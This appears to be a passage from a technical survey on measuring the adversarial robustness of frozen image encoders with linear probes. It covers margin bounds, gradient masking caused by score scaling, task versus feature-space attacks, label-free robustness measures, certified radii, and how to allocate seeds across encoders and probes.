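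*Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the condition to the pixels by dividing r(x), again for a probe without a bias, by the largest factor by which the encoder stretches small input changes near x. This gives a lower bound on the Euclidean size of any successful perturbation. If r(x) is 0.5 and the encoder stretches changes by at most 10, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.05. Pretraining controls the stretching factor, but r(x) also depends on the angle between the features and w_y − w_j, a vector that only the training of the probe determines.

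They therefore penalise the largest singular value of every layer except the last, since engineers discard the last layer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they pretrained small supervised networks, then replaced the classifier with a new one trained on the frozen features. The new classifier was harder to attack than those from networks pretrained with no penalty or with a penalty on every layer.

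### Training length, weight decay and standardisation

Multiplying W and b by the same number leaves r(x) unchanged, because the number cancels between the numerator and the denominator. A training choice can therefore affect robust accuracy only by changing the direction of the weights or the relative size of the biases.

Longer training changes the direction of w_y − w_j. If a probe starts at W = 0 and the classes have equal size, the first gradient step makes w_y − w_j proportional to the difference between the two class means. Later, images with a large lead contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the updates depend mostly on images near a boundary. When the probe can separate the training images perfectly, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow, so without weight decay it never reaches a minimum. With two classes, the direction then slowly approaches the one that maximises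 the smallest r(x) in the training set, but the typical image may end up closer to the boundary than after a short run.

Weight decay penalises large weights, and a feature that differs between two classes by only 0.01 needs a weight of 100 to add 1 to the correct class's lead. The probe therefore relies more on features with larger class differences. This raises robust accuracy if the attacker can easily change the features with small differences, and lowers it if those features are the stable ones.

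Standardisation subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation before the feature reaches the probe. Any probe on standardised features is equivalent to some probe on the raw features, so the set of possible classifiers stays the same, but standardisation changes which one training finds. In the earlier two-feature example, the classes lay at ±2 and ±0.5, and the attacker could shift the features by 3 and 0.1. A probe with weights of 4 and 1 failed on every image under attack. After standardisation, the classes lie at ±1 on both features and training weights them equally. An image of the positive class scores 1 + 1 = 2, and the attacker can subtract only 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7. Accuracy under attack rises from 0% to 100% without any training on attacked images.

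The opposite can also happen. If the attacker could instead shift the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 1, the raw probe would survive (8.5 against 3) and the standardised probe would fail (2 against 2.25). Standardisation is therefore part of the classifier, so the attack has to pass through it, and an evaluator who computes r(x) has to measure the displacement after standardisation.

### The transfer theorem and how tight it is

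The margin condition applies to one image at a time. Nern and colleagues also bound the average damage. Let L be the expected cross-entropy on clean images and L_adv the expected cross-entropy under the worst allowed perturbation. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the draw of n images,

L_adv − L ≤ 2 · maxⱼ‖wⱼ‖ · S + C √( ln(2/ρ) / (2n) ), where S = (1/n) Σ max over δ of ‖f(xᵢ + δ) − f(xᵢ)‖.

S, the adversarial sensitivity score, needs no labels, so an evaluator can compute it before choosing a task. The factor 2 appears because the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores is p − y, and the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 2. The last term allows for sampling error. With 10,000 images, a maximum loss C of 10 and 95% confidence, it is about 0.14.

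The proof assumes a linear last layer without a bias, a loss that changes at a bounded rate as the scores change, a finite maximum loss, and images drawn independently of the trained model. It assumes nothing about how the encoder was pretrained, so the theorem covers both supervised and self-supervised encoders. For the average over a fixed set of images, the bound holds without the last term or the assumption of a finite maximum loss.

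The experiments used two supervised, adversarially trained encoders from RobustBench, with probes trained on clean images. The attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and at 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and Intel Image contains photographs of landscapes and streets.

| Encoder, probe task | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Images meeting the margin condition (%) | Sensitivity score |
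|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 42.2 | 13.4 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 | 56.2 | 10.1 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100, Intel Image | 78.5 | 56.8 | 26.3 | 1.05 |
| ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 16.0 | 0.1 | 15.7 |
| ImageNet, Fashion-MNIST | 87.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| ImageNet, Intel Image | 91.2 | 85.3 | 56.2 | 2.75 |

Every image that met the condition survived the attack, as the theorem requires, but most of the surviving images did not meet it. In the first row, about a third of them did, and the appendix gives a lower share, 11.3%, for the same test. The gap was much wider when Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels instead of 256 for the ImageNet encoder. Accuracy under attack was then 57%, but only 0.2% of the images met the condition.

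The bound on the loss is even looser. For the first row, where the largest weight norm is 4.4, it allows the loss to rise by 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or 8.6, but the measured rise was 0.74. Across the six cases, the bound exceeded the measured rise by a factor of roughly 12 to 55. Both results depend on the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which assumes that the longest possible displacement points straight at the nearest boundary, and this rarely happens in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

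The theorem requires the largest displacement that any allowed perturbation can cause, but PGD finds a large one that may not be the largest. An image may seem to meet the condition only because the search missed a larger displacement, so these percentages are estimates rather than certified values.

The sensitivity score is most useful for comparing datasets on one encoder. For the ImageNet encoder it was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, and accuracy under attack collapsed on the last two. The score is unreliable for comparing encoders, because multiplying all features by 10 raises it tenfold, while a probe with weights a tenth of the size makes the same decisions. In the table, the ImageNet encoder has a higher score on Intel Image than the CIFAR-100 encoder has on Fashion-MNIST, yet its probe keeps a much larger share of its clean accuracy, although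 the attack budget was also smaller.

The score is also no longer predictive once the encoder is unfrozen. Full fine-tuning of the CIFAR-100 encoder on clean CIFAR-10 images raised the score from 0.98 to 8.93 and cut accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 3.9%. With the ImageNet encoder, the same procedure lowered the score from 15.7 to 12.6 and raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 38.4%.

Nern and colleagues read the theorem as an argument for weight decay, because smaller weights give a smaller bound. With weight decay, the largest weight norm in the first case fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. This shows that weight decay makes the loss less sensitive, but not that it makes more predictions robust. Halving W halves the bound without changing any predictions, and they report no accuracies under attack for the probes with weight decay. Relative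 to the weight norm, the rise in loss grew, from 0.08 to 0.11 when divided by twice the norm.

### When the scale of the scores stops an attack

The scale of W and b does not affect robust accuracy, but it can affect the measured accuracy under attack. The pixel gradient that PGD follows contains the factor p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. With two classes, if the true class's logit leads by m, both entries of this factor have size 1/(1 + eᵐ). At a lead of 5, that is 0.0067. If the evaluator multiplies W and b by 10, the lead becomes 50 and the size falls to about 2 × 10⁻²².

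A small gradient alone does not stop maximum-norm PGD, which uses only the signs of its entries. Rounding does. Most software computes these quantities in 32-bit arithmetic, where two things go wrong in turn:

- Above a lead of about 17, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1. Its entry in p − y becomes zero, so the gradient still pulls the image towards the other class but no longer pushes it away from its own.
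- Above a lead of about 104, the probability of the other class rounds to zero as well. The whole gradient is then zero, and so is its sign.

Some hardware rounds very small numbers to zero earlier, which lowers the second limit to about 87. Once the gradient is zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, so the evaluator has in effect tested the model against random noise. For an image with a lead of 12, the attack might succeed under the original probe and fail under the rescaled one, where the lead is 120. Accuracy under attack then rises through a form of gradient masking, even though both probes make the same decision on every input.

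This can happen even when nobody deliberately rescales the probe. Long training without weight decay enlarges the weights, and tightly clustered features produce large gaps between the top class's logit and the others. Training length and weight decay can therefore alter a score by rotating the decision boundary or by changing the scale, but only the change in the boundary is a difference in robustness.

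Evaluators can remove the scale from the attack by using a different loss. The difference of logits ratio, a loss that AutoAttack uses in one of its four attacks in a targeted form, is

DLR = −(z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the scores are 12, 0 and −3 and the first class is correct. The loss is −12/15 = −0.8. After multiplication by 10 the scores are 120, 0 and −30, and the loss is −120/150, again −0.8. Since the two probes give the same loss at every input, they also give the same gradient, and the attack takes the same steps on both. Adding a constant to all scores makes no difference either.

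The ratio needs at least three classes. For a two-class probe, the evaluator can maximise z_j − z_y directly. The gradient of this difference grows with the scale, but its signs stay the same. Neither loss helps if the gradient vanishes inside the encoder.

An evaluator can easily check the result of any existing attack by dividing W and b by 10, or by whatever number brings typical leads down to about 1, and running the attack again. This doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions, so if accuracy under attack falls, the first figure was too high. Dividing by a very large number doesn't help, because the predicted probabilities become nearly equal and the cross-entropy then moves the image towards all the wrong classes at once instead of the closest one.

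### Adversarially trained and reinitialised probes

In most of the results in the previous section, adversarial linear fine-tuning (ALF) improved on a probe trained on clean images. Rahamim and Naeh (2022), in *Robustness Through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training*, found the reverse. Their method, CLAF, pretrains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive loss that treats images of the same class as partners. After 60 epochs it adds attacked images as further partners. Generating these images requires a classifier, so before each epoch of encoder training CLAF trains a linear helper classifier for five epochs on the frozen encoder. This keeps the attacks suited to the encoder as it changes. After pretraining, Rahamim and Naeh freeze the encoder and train a final probe.

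The first row of the table is their default. The helper trains on attacked images and keeps its weights from one epoch to the next, while the final probe starts from scratch and trains on clean images. Each of the other rows changes one choice. The attack is 10-step PGD.

| Change from the default | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack, 8/255 (%) | Under attack, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 60.4 | 48.3 |
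| Final probe trained on attacked images | 81.9 | 50.7 | 36.5 |
| Final probe starts from the helper's weights | 92.4 | 60.9 | 48.3 |
| Helper trained on clean images | 92.3 | 56.1 | 47.5 |
| Helper reinitialised before each epoch | 92.2 | 60.8 | 49.5 |

Training the final probe on attacked images lowered its accuracy under the same kind of attack by 9.7 points. A bad starting point is unlikely to explain this drop, because on a frozen encoder the cross-entropy is a convex function of W and b, so it has no local minima other than the global one. The worst-case loss over all perturbations is also convex, because it is a maximum of convex functions. Full optimisation against an exact attack should therefore have achieved a worst-case training loss at least as low as the clean probe's. Test accuracy can still fall, and training may have been incomplete, but 9.7 points is a large difference.

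The 60.4% may also be too high because the attack worked badly against the clean probe. A contrastive loss with labels pulls each class into a tight cluster, which is an arrangement that produces large leads and vanishing gradients. Rahamim and Naeh's baselines give this explanation some support. The same contrastive pretraining without any attacked images kept 18.3% accuracy at 8/255 and 9.1% at 16/255, while an ordinary supervised network kept 0.0% at both. They found that 100 PGD steps left CLAF at 60.03%, but extra steps don't help when the gradient is zero. A run with rescaled weights or the difference of logits ratio would test the explanation directly. Until someone does that, the result is poor evidence against ALF.

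Reinitialisation had little effect. Starting the final probe afresh rather than from the helper's weights changed the score by 0.5 points, and reinitialising the helper added 0.4 points at 8/255. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 0.5 points from the choice of images alone, and Rahamim and Naeh report no repeated runs. A small effect is expected for the final probe because its training problem is convex, so different starting points should lead to similar solutions if training runs long enough. This reasoning does not extend to the helper, because its attacks shape the encoder. Training the helper on attacked images added 4.3 points at 8/255 but only 0.8 at 16/255.

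### Fixed recipes and hyperparameter searches

The learning rate, weight decay and choice of features also affect clean accuracy, and evaluators disagree about how widely to search for good values. Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Prototypes Collapse*, studied self-supervised methods that assign images to prototypes, which are learned vectors that act as cluster centres. In many of these methods, a large share of the prototypes become nearly identical, or collapse, which their own method prevents. When they evaluated it with the linear-probe recipe of DINO, a widely used distillation method, accuracy was much lower than they expected from the results of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same features. They suspect that the recipe suits encoders with collapsed prototypes. They report that the developers of two methods with more diverse prototypes searched far more widely,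 over 30 configurations for CAPI and more than 100 for DINOv2.

Even after Arteaga and colleagues adopted the 30-configuration search, the ranking depended on the classifier. With a small vision transformer pretrained for 800 epochs, their encoder beat DINO with nearest neighbours (75.3% to 74.5%) but trailed it with a linear probe (76.4% to 77.0%). They recommend relying on the nearest-neighbour figure because it needs no tuning, which is a fair argument, although this choice also favours their own method.

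Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, measured how much performance is lost by always taking features from the same location in a network. They trained nearly 90,000 probes on standardised features from 15 vision models and compared the usual location, the last layer's output, with every other location. The activations inside the last layer's feedforward block beat the usual location in 63.7% of 270 combinations of model and dataset. On average, they gave 42% of the gain available from choosing the best location for each combination. These activations usually have more dimensions than the layer's output, so the probe also has more weights, which may explain part of the gain.

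The gains differed across encoders, which affects comparisons between supervised and self-supervised training. Among the models with 307 million parameters, the supervised transformer averaged 66.0% at the usual location and the self-supervised DINOv3 averaged 79.8%. Using the best location for each dataset added 4.4 points to the supervised model's average and 1.7 to DINOv3's, which narrowed the gap from 13.8 points to 11.1. Odonnat and colleagues chose the best locations by test accuracy, as they acknowledge, so the gains are upper limits.

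A fixed recipe takes little compute, is easy to reproduce and is the same for everyone, but it favours the encoders its developers tuned it for. A search over configurations brings each encoder closer to its best result but also overstates that result, because the highest of many noisy accuracies is partly due to luck. If the configurations were equally good and their validation accuracies varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of 30 would exceed the average by about 0.6 points and the best of 100 by about 0.75. Every encoder in a comparison therefore needs the same search, and the search must not use the test images.

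These studies measured only clean accuracy, and choosing the probe's settings is harder when robustness is measured too. A search by clean accuracy picks almost at random among probes that tie, even if their boundaries lie at very different distances from the data. A search by accuracy under attack avoids this, but if the attack uses cross-entropy, the search can favor the settings that most inflate the probe's output scores, such as long training without weight decay. An evaluator who searches this way needs a scale-invariant attack loss during the search as well as in the final test.

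## Attacking the classifier or attacking the features

An attacker who knows the probe can try to move the features across a class boundary, while one who knows only the encoder can still try to move them as far as possible. These attacks maximise different quantities, so an encoder may withstand one and fail under the other.

### Two objectives

With ℓ the cross-entropy and Δ the set of allowed changes, the attacker chooses δ in Δ to maximise one of these:

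- Task attack: ℓ(W f(x + δ) + b, y).
- Embedding attack: ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.

PGD can maximise either. For the embedding attack, the pixel gradient of half the squared distance is

J(x + δ)ᵀ ( f(x + δ) − f(x) ),

with J again the matrix of derivatives of f. At δ = 0 this is zero, so the attack has to start from a random point near the image. The formula contains no label and no predicted probabilities, so large scores cannot stall this attack as they can stall one that uses cross-entropy. This makes the embedding attack a useful check. A task attack has more information, so if it leaves more images correctly classified than an embedding attack with the same budget and number of steps, the task attack has probably gone wrong.

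A large displacement does not guarantee a change of class. Suppose a probe classifies images by the sign of the first of two features, and an image has features (1, 0). The attacker can move the first feature by up to 1.2 and the second by up to 5. The task attack lowers the first feature to −0.2, which flips the prediction with a displacement of 1.2. The embedding attack uses the full range of both features and reaches a displacement of about 5.1, but raising the first feature to 2.2 gives the same displacement as lowering it to −0.2. If the attack raises it, the image ends up further from the boundary than it started.

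This hardly matters on a very sensitive encoder, because an attack can move the features so far that they end up in another class in almost any direction. The two attacks should therefore disagree mainly on encoders that limit how far the features move, which adversarial pretraining tries to produce.

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, use the angle between feature vectors instead of the distance. They subtract the average feature vector μ of a set of training images and minimise the cosine similarity of f(x + δ) − μ and f(x) − μ. Without this centring, a large offset shared by all images would make any two feature vectors look similar. They also propose a measure of how much an attacker loses by ignoring the task:

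η = 100 × (score under embedding attack − clean score) / (score under task attack − clean score).

At η = 0 the embedding attack does no damage, and at η = 100 it does as much as the task attack.

### A defence that stops only one attack

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, ran both kinds of attack on three tasks: classification, semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) and depth estimation (predicting each pixel's distance from the camera). They froze vision transformers from DINO and its successor DINOv2 and trained one linear layer per task. They chose these encoders because features from SimCLR and SimSiam, which they had also tried, were too poor for segmentation and depth estimation.

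Kowalczuk and colleagues defended the DINO encoder with DeACL, which trains a second encoder to imitate the first and to keep its own features stable under attack. They trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet. All attacks had a budget of 8/255, a random start and 20 steps of 2/255. The embedding attack targeted the transformer's summary vector for classification and its patch vectors for depth estimation and segmentation. The task attacks were ordinary PGD for classification, PGD on a depth loss for depth estimation, and SegPGD for segmentation. SegPGD concentrates at first on the pixels that are still correctly classified and later weights all pixels about equally.

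Each cell of the table gives the result for the ordinary DINO encoder first and for its DeACL version second. Segmentation scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap of predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. The last column gives η, computed from these rounded scores.

| Dataset and measure | Clean | Embedding attack | Task attack | η (%) |
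|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.01 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 99 / 20 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.00 / 0.55 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 100 / 25 |
| STL-10, accuracy | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.83 | 0.00 / 0.23 | 100 / 19 |
| ADE20k, mIoU | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 100 / 43 |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.06 / 0.31 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 100 / 15 |
| PASCAL VOC, mIoU | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.06 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 89 / 43 |
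| NYU Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.61 / 0.68 | 1.28 / 0.92 | 1.79 / 1.71 | 57 / 23 |

On the ordinary encoder, the embedding attack did nearly as much damage as the task attack, except on depth. DeACL blocked most of the embedding attack but almost none of the task attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 1% to 73% under the embedding attack, but only from 0% to 2% under PGD, so an evaluator who ran only the embedding attack would greatly overestimate its robustness. Both 73% and 2% are valid upper bounds on DeACL's robust accuracy, but 2% is far tighter.

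DeACL clearly helped against the task attack only on STL-10, where accuracy under PGD rose only from 0% to 23%. Since 83% of the images survived the embedding attack, at least 60% of the images survived that attack but failed under PGD. On those images, PGD probably moved the representation a shorter distance than the embedding attack did, but it changed the class because it moved the representation towards a decision boundary.

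The result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose DeACL encoder kept 53.95% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 with a clean probe. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on other datasets, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on CIFAR-10. The STL-10 result fits this explanation, because STL-10's images come from ImageNet. The fine-tuning settings could also contribute. Kowalczuk and colleagues used attacks of 4/255, half the test budget, and no weight decay. The weight decay setting had changed DeACL's results by 10 points in the original experiments. Without a test at 4/255, it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the larger budget.

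Longer training is unlikely to close the gap. Resistance to the embedding attack rose during roughly the first 10 epochs and then levelled off, while resistance to the task attacks barely changed except on STL-10. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest adding adversarial training for each intended task, which removes much of the appeal of a general encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) instead proposes a single round of adversarial tuning, over several encoders with different pretraining, to protect every later task. Testing that claim requires attacks on each task's own loss, because DeACL's gains disappeared under such attacks.

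### Comparing tasks on one frozen encoder

Comparisons between tasks have the same problem if the attack objective changes with the task. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen DINOv2 encoder on four tasks and PaliGemma, a model that captions images and answers questions about them, on two more. Every attack had a budget of 3/255 and ran for 50 steps. The table shows results without any defence. SIA is an attack that averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image.

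| Model and task | Attack objective | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, classification (accuracy, %) | task loss | 94.89 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| DINOv2, segmentation (mIoU, %) | task loss | 79.26 | 10.50 | 21.26 |
| DINOv2, depth (error, lower is better) | task loss | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 |
| DINOv2, retrieval (mean average precision, %) | features | 84.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| PaliGemma, captioning (SPICE score) | features | 24.85 | 12.24 | 5.79 |
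| PaliGemma, yes/no questions (accuracy, %) | features | 95.94 | 82.44 | 70.97 |
| PaliGemma, open questions (accuracy, %) | features | 77.12 | 51.79 | 32.70 |

Retrieval performance collapsed, as retrieval ranks images by the similarity of their features, so attacking the features is close to attacking the task. PaliGemma kept much more of its performance. This might be because the language model on top of the encoder reduces the damage, or because the attack was weaker, since it never used the answers. SIA, with the same objective and budget, lowered accuracy on yes/no questions by 11 points more than PGD did, so the PGD figure was a loose upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Without an attack through the answers themselves, these results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

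The choice of task loss may matter too. Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked depth estimation on the same size of DINOv2 encoder and the same dataset with a budget of 8/255, which raised the error to 2.60. Belousov and colleagues raised it to 6.41 with less than half that budget. They maximised the reported error directly, while Kowalczuk and colleagues maximised a training loss based on logarithms of depth and on differences between neighbouring pixels. The number of steps and the layers on top of the encoder also differed, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

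The defence in *Dithering Defense* leaves the encoder unchanged. It reduces each colour channel of the image to a few levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, and blurs the result. With three levels, classification accuracy was 90.83% on clean images and 79.55% under SIA. The lowest accuracy against an attacker who knew about the dithering was 77.33%, but this may not be close to the true robust accuracy, for two reasons. First, accuracy rose to 89.91% when the attacker rounded the image to three levels at every step, as the defence does. Extra knowledge can't make a well-optimised attack worse, because the attacker could ignore it, so the approximate gradients probably misled the search. Second, the attack, as Belousov and colleagues describe it, imitated the rounding but not the blur, which is easy to compute gradients through.

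### Measuring robustness without labels

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, consider an attacker who can download the encoder but has no access to the classifier. In what they call impersonation, the attacker pulls an image's features towards those of a chosen target image t by minimising ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖, instead of pushing them away from their starting point. If a picture of a cat acquires the features of a dog, any classifier on that encoder is likely to label it a dog.

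They also define measures that need neither labels nor a classifier. Let x̂ be the allowed version of x whose features lie furthest from f(x), and let x→x′ be the version of x whose features come closest to those of another image x′. With d the distance between feature vectors:

- Breakaway risk is the probability, over random pairs of images, that d(f(x̂), f(x′)) < d(f(x̂), f(x)). The attacked image is then closer to an unrelated image than to its own original.
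- Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked images x̂ for which no other image in the dataset is closer than the original.
- Overlap risk is the probability that d(f(x), f(x′→x)) < d(f(x), f(x→x′)). An attacked copy of the other image then resembles x more than an attacked copy of x does.
- Adversarial margin is the right-hand distance in that inequality subtracted from the left-hand one, divided by d(f(x), f(x′)). A negative margin means overlap.

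Suppose the clean features of two images, x and x′, are 10 apart. If the attacker can bring x′ to within 4 of x and move x by 5 towards x′, the margin is (4 − 5)/10, or −10%. If the attacker can bring x′ no closer than 7 and move x by only 2, the margin is (7 − 2)/10, or 50%. Multiplying all features by a constant does not change any of the four measures, so they are safer for comparing encoders than the sensitivity score of Nern and colleagues.

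Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested encoders on PASS, an image collection without people, and then checked them with a linear probe. They attacked pictures of cats to resemble dogs and vice versa, without using the probe, and counted how often the attacks fooled it. The table shows some of their results in per cent. "Fine-tuned" means 10 further epochs of pretraining with attacks on the contrastive loss, and the margin is the median.

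| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Adversarial margin | Impersonation, 10 steps | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 0.120 | 92.5 | −18.6 | 76.5 | 89.9 |
| PixPro | 0.190 | 39.6 | 4.1 | 71.3 | 86.7 |
| AMDIM | 0.414 | 34.3 | 2.7 | 71.9 | 91.0 |
| SimCLR | 0.039 | 45.6 | 1.2 | 74.5 | 88.6 |
| SimSiam | 0.146 | 40.7 | 1.6 | 52.4 | 80.6 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.254 | 91.8 | −16.5 | 62.8 | 76.4 |
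| MoCo v2, fine-tuned | 0.000 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 54.6 | 71.9 |
| MoCo v3 (transformer) | 0.230 | 62.8 | −3.4 | 52.4 | 90.2 |
| MoCo v3, fine-tuned | 0.285 | 4.4 | 26.6 | 76.0 | 95.4 |

No ordinary encoder was best on every measure. Among the seven ordinary ResNet-50 encoders, AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk. The supervised encoder had the second-lowest breakaway risk but the second-highest overlap risk, so these measures do not settle the dispute over supervision. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was at most 0.1% for all seven, too low to separate them, but reached 64.4% for the fine-tuned MoCo v2.

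The check against the probe gave mixed results. For MoCo v2, fine-tuning improved every label-free measure, tripled certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.935, and more than halved impersonation after 3 steps (34.2% to 15.2%). After 50 steps the improvement was only 4.5 points, although Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that the attacked images then showed distortions a person could notice. For MoCo v3, fine-tuning cut overlap risk from 62.8% to 4.4% but raised impersonation after 10 steps from 52.4% to 76.0%. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suspect that the learning rate was too low for the transformer. Overlap risk and impersonation also disagreed among the ordinary ResNet-50 encoders. AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk but was the easiest to impersonate after 50 steps, while MoCo v2 had one of the highest and was the hardest.

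Short attacks may explain part of this. The estimate of overlap risk used 10 steps of 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so each pixel value could move by at most 0.01 from its random starting point, although the stated budget was 0.05. Some differences between encoders disappear with more steps. After 5 steps of the embedding attack, the typical displacement exceeded 14.4% of the distances between clean images for PixPro and 98.7% for the supervised encoder. After 50 steps, it exceeded 99.9% for both, so the 5-step attack mostly measured how quickly the features could be moved.

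Label-free measures are more relevant when the encoder's developer does not know the later tasks, or when an attacker can't reach the classifier. They also suit retrieval, where nearest neighbours are the output. But a private probe offers limited protection if the attacker can guess the task, because they can train a substitute on the same public encoder. Similar data should produce a similar linear probe, so a task attack on the substitute should often work on the original.

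The measures are misleading when distance in feature space is a poor predictor of the probe's decision. They count movement along features that the probe ignores, and they miss short displacements that cross a nearby decision boundary. An encoder can also score well on them by discarding information. The constant encoder that Gowal and colleagues describe has a breakaway risk of 0, an overlap risk of 0 and a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 100%, because no distance is strictly smaller than another. Petrov and Kwiatkowska recommend reporting the measures together with the clean accuracy of a linear probe, which would expose this case.

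### What a certified bound guarantees

All these measures depend on how well an attack searches. A certified bound on an encoder holds for every perturbation up to a given size. In its simplest form, it gives an input radius R for an image x and a feature radius R_F such that

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ < R_F whenever ‖δ‖₂ < R.

This alone does not show whether the predicted class can change. If R_F is no larger than r(x), the distance to the probe's nearest boundary, the prediction provably stays the same for every perturbation shorter than R.

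In *REaaS*, Qu, Jia and Gong (2023) designed a cloud service around this division of labour. The customer calculates R_F from a private classifier, and the service, which keeps the encoder private, returns an R. The service finds R by trying different values and calculating, for each one, an upper limit on how far every feature can move. Their pretraining method penalises the product of the largest stretching factors of the encoder's layers, because the features' displacement can't exceed that product times the length of δ.

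A certified radius guarantees only a minimum level of robustness, so a small one may reflect a loose calculation. For encoders pretrained on Tiny ImageNet and used with a classifier for house numbers, the average certified radius was 0.011 for an ordinary MoCo encoder, 0.014 for RoCL and 0.275 for the method of Qu and colleagues. RoCL clearly outperforms ordinary encoders under PGD, but its certified radius is almost as small as the ordinary MoCo encoder's.

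*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies a modified encoder that smooths the features over random noise added to the image. It guarantees a lower limit on the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features, and one version gives the radius within which the similarity stays at or above 0.5. A similarity of 0.5 allows the feature vector to turn by up to 60 degrees, so for a probe without a bias, this guarantee protects a prediction only if the nearest class boundary is more than 60 degrees away.

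## Repeating the experiment over initialisations

Accuracy under attack, measured with one encoder and one probe, is one of many possible results, because pretraining, probe training and the attack are all partly random. Repeating any of them would give a slightly different number. The evaluator should choose what to repeat based on whether the claim is about one encoder or the method that produced it.

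### Encoder seeds, probe seeds and attack seeds

Besides the encoder and the probe, the attack has its own seed, which fixes PGD's random starting point and the trials of the one AutoAttack attack that searches at random. Repeating each part supports a different claim:

- Attack seeds test how reliably the search works against one fixed classifier.
- Probe seeds test a claim about one checkpoint, meaning one saved set of encoder weights, under a given recipe for the probe.
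- Encoder seeds test a claim about a training method, for example that SimCLR produces more robust features than supervised training.

Attack seeds need separate treatment because a failed search can only make a model look more robust. Suppose adversarial perturbations exist for 500 of 10,000 correctly classified test images, and each run of the attack has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. The measured accuracy is then 2.5 points too high on average, but its standard deviation across runs is only 0.11 points. Close agreement between attack seeds therefore doesn't show that the attack is strong. The evaluator should report the per-example worst case over the runs instead of their average. After five runs, only about 16 of the 500 images would still be counted as robust.

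Croce and colleagues examined this source of variation by rerunning AutoAttack with different random seeds on a few RobustBench models. Their leaderboard can also be used to check how strong AutoAttack is. For the three highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models at the time, all trained adversarially with labels, no additional attack gave a result more than 0.06 points below AutoAttack's. Both comparisons use models that have already been trained, so neither measures how the results would change if the models were trained again.

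### Why extra probes cannot replace extra encoders

Probes trained on the same encoder share whatever good or bad luck that encoder had. A simple model writes the accuracy of probe j on encoder i as

Yᵢⱼ = μ + Eᵢ + Pᵢⱼ,

where μ is the method's long-run average, Eᵢ is the encoder's deviation from it, with standard deviation σ_E, and Pᵢⱼ is the probe's deviation, with standard deviation σ_P. If an evaluator trains n_P probes on each of n_E encoders and averages all the results, the variance of that average is

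σ_E²/n_E + σ_P²/(n_E·n_P).

Training more probes per encoder shrinks only the term with σ_P. Suppose σ_E is 2 points and σ_P is 0.5. An evaluator who trains 20 probes on one encoder will calculate a standard error of 0.5/√20, or 0.11 points, which is correct for that checkpoint. But as an estimate for the method, the same average has a standard error of √(4 + 0.0125), or about 2.0 points, 18 times as large. Every design in the table trains 20 probes.

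| Encoders | Probes per encoder | Standard error for the method (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.46 |

Training an encoder takes much more compute than training a probe, so the last design may exceed the compute budget. If each encoder takes compute c_E and each probe, including the attacks on it, takes c_P, the most efficient number of probes per encoder is (σ_P/σ_E)·√(c_E/c_P). The spreads above give σ_P/σ_E = 0.25, so if an encoder takes 100 times as much compute as a probe, the most efficient number is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The evaluator should then train two or three probes per encoder and use the rest of the budget for more encoders.

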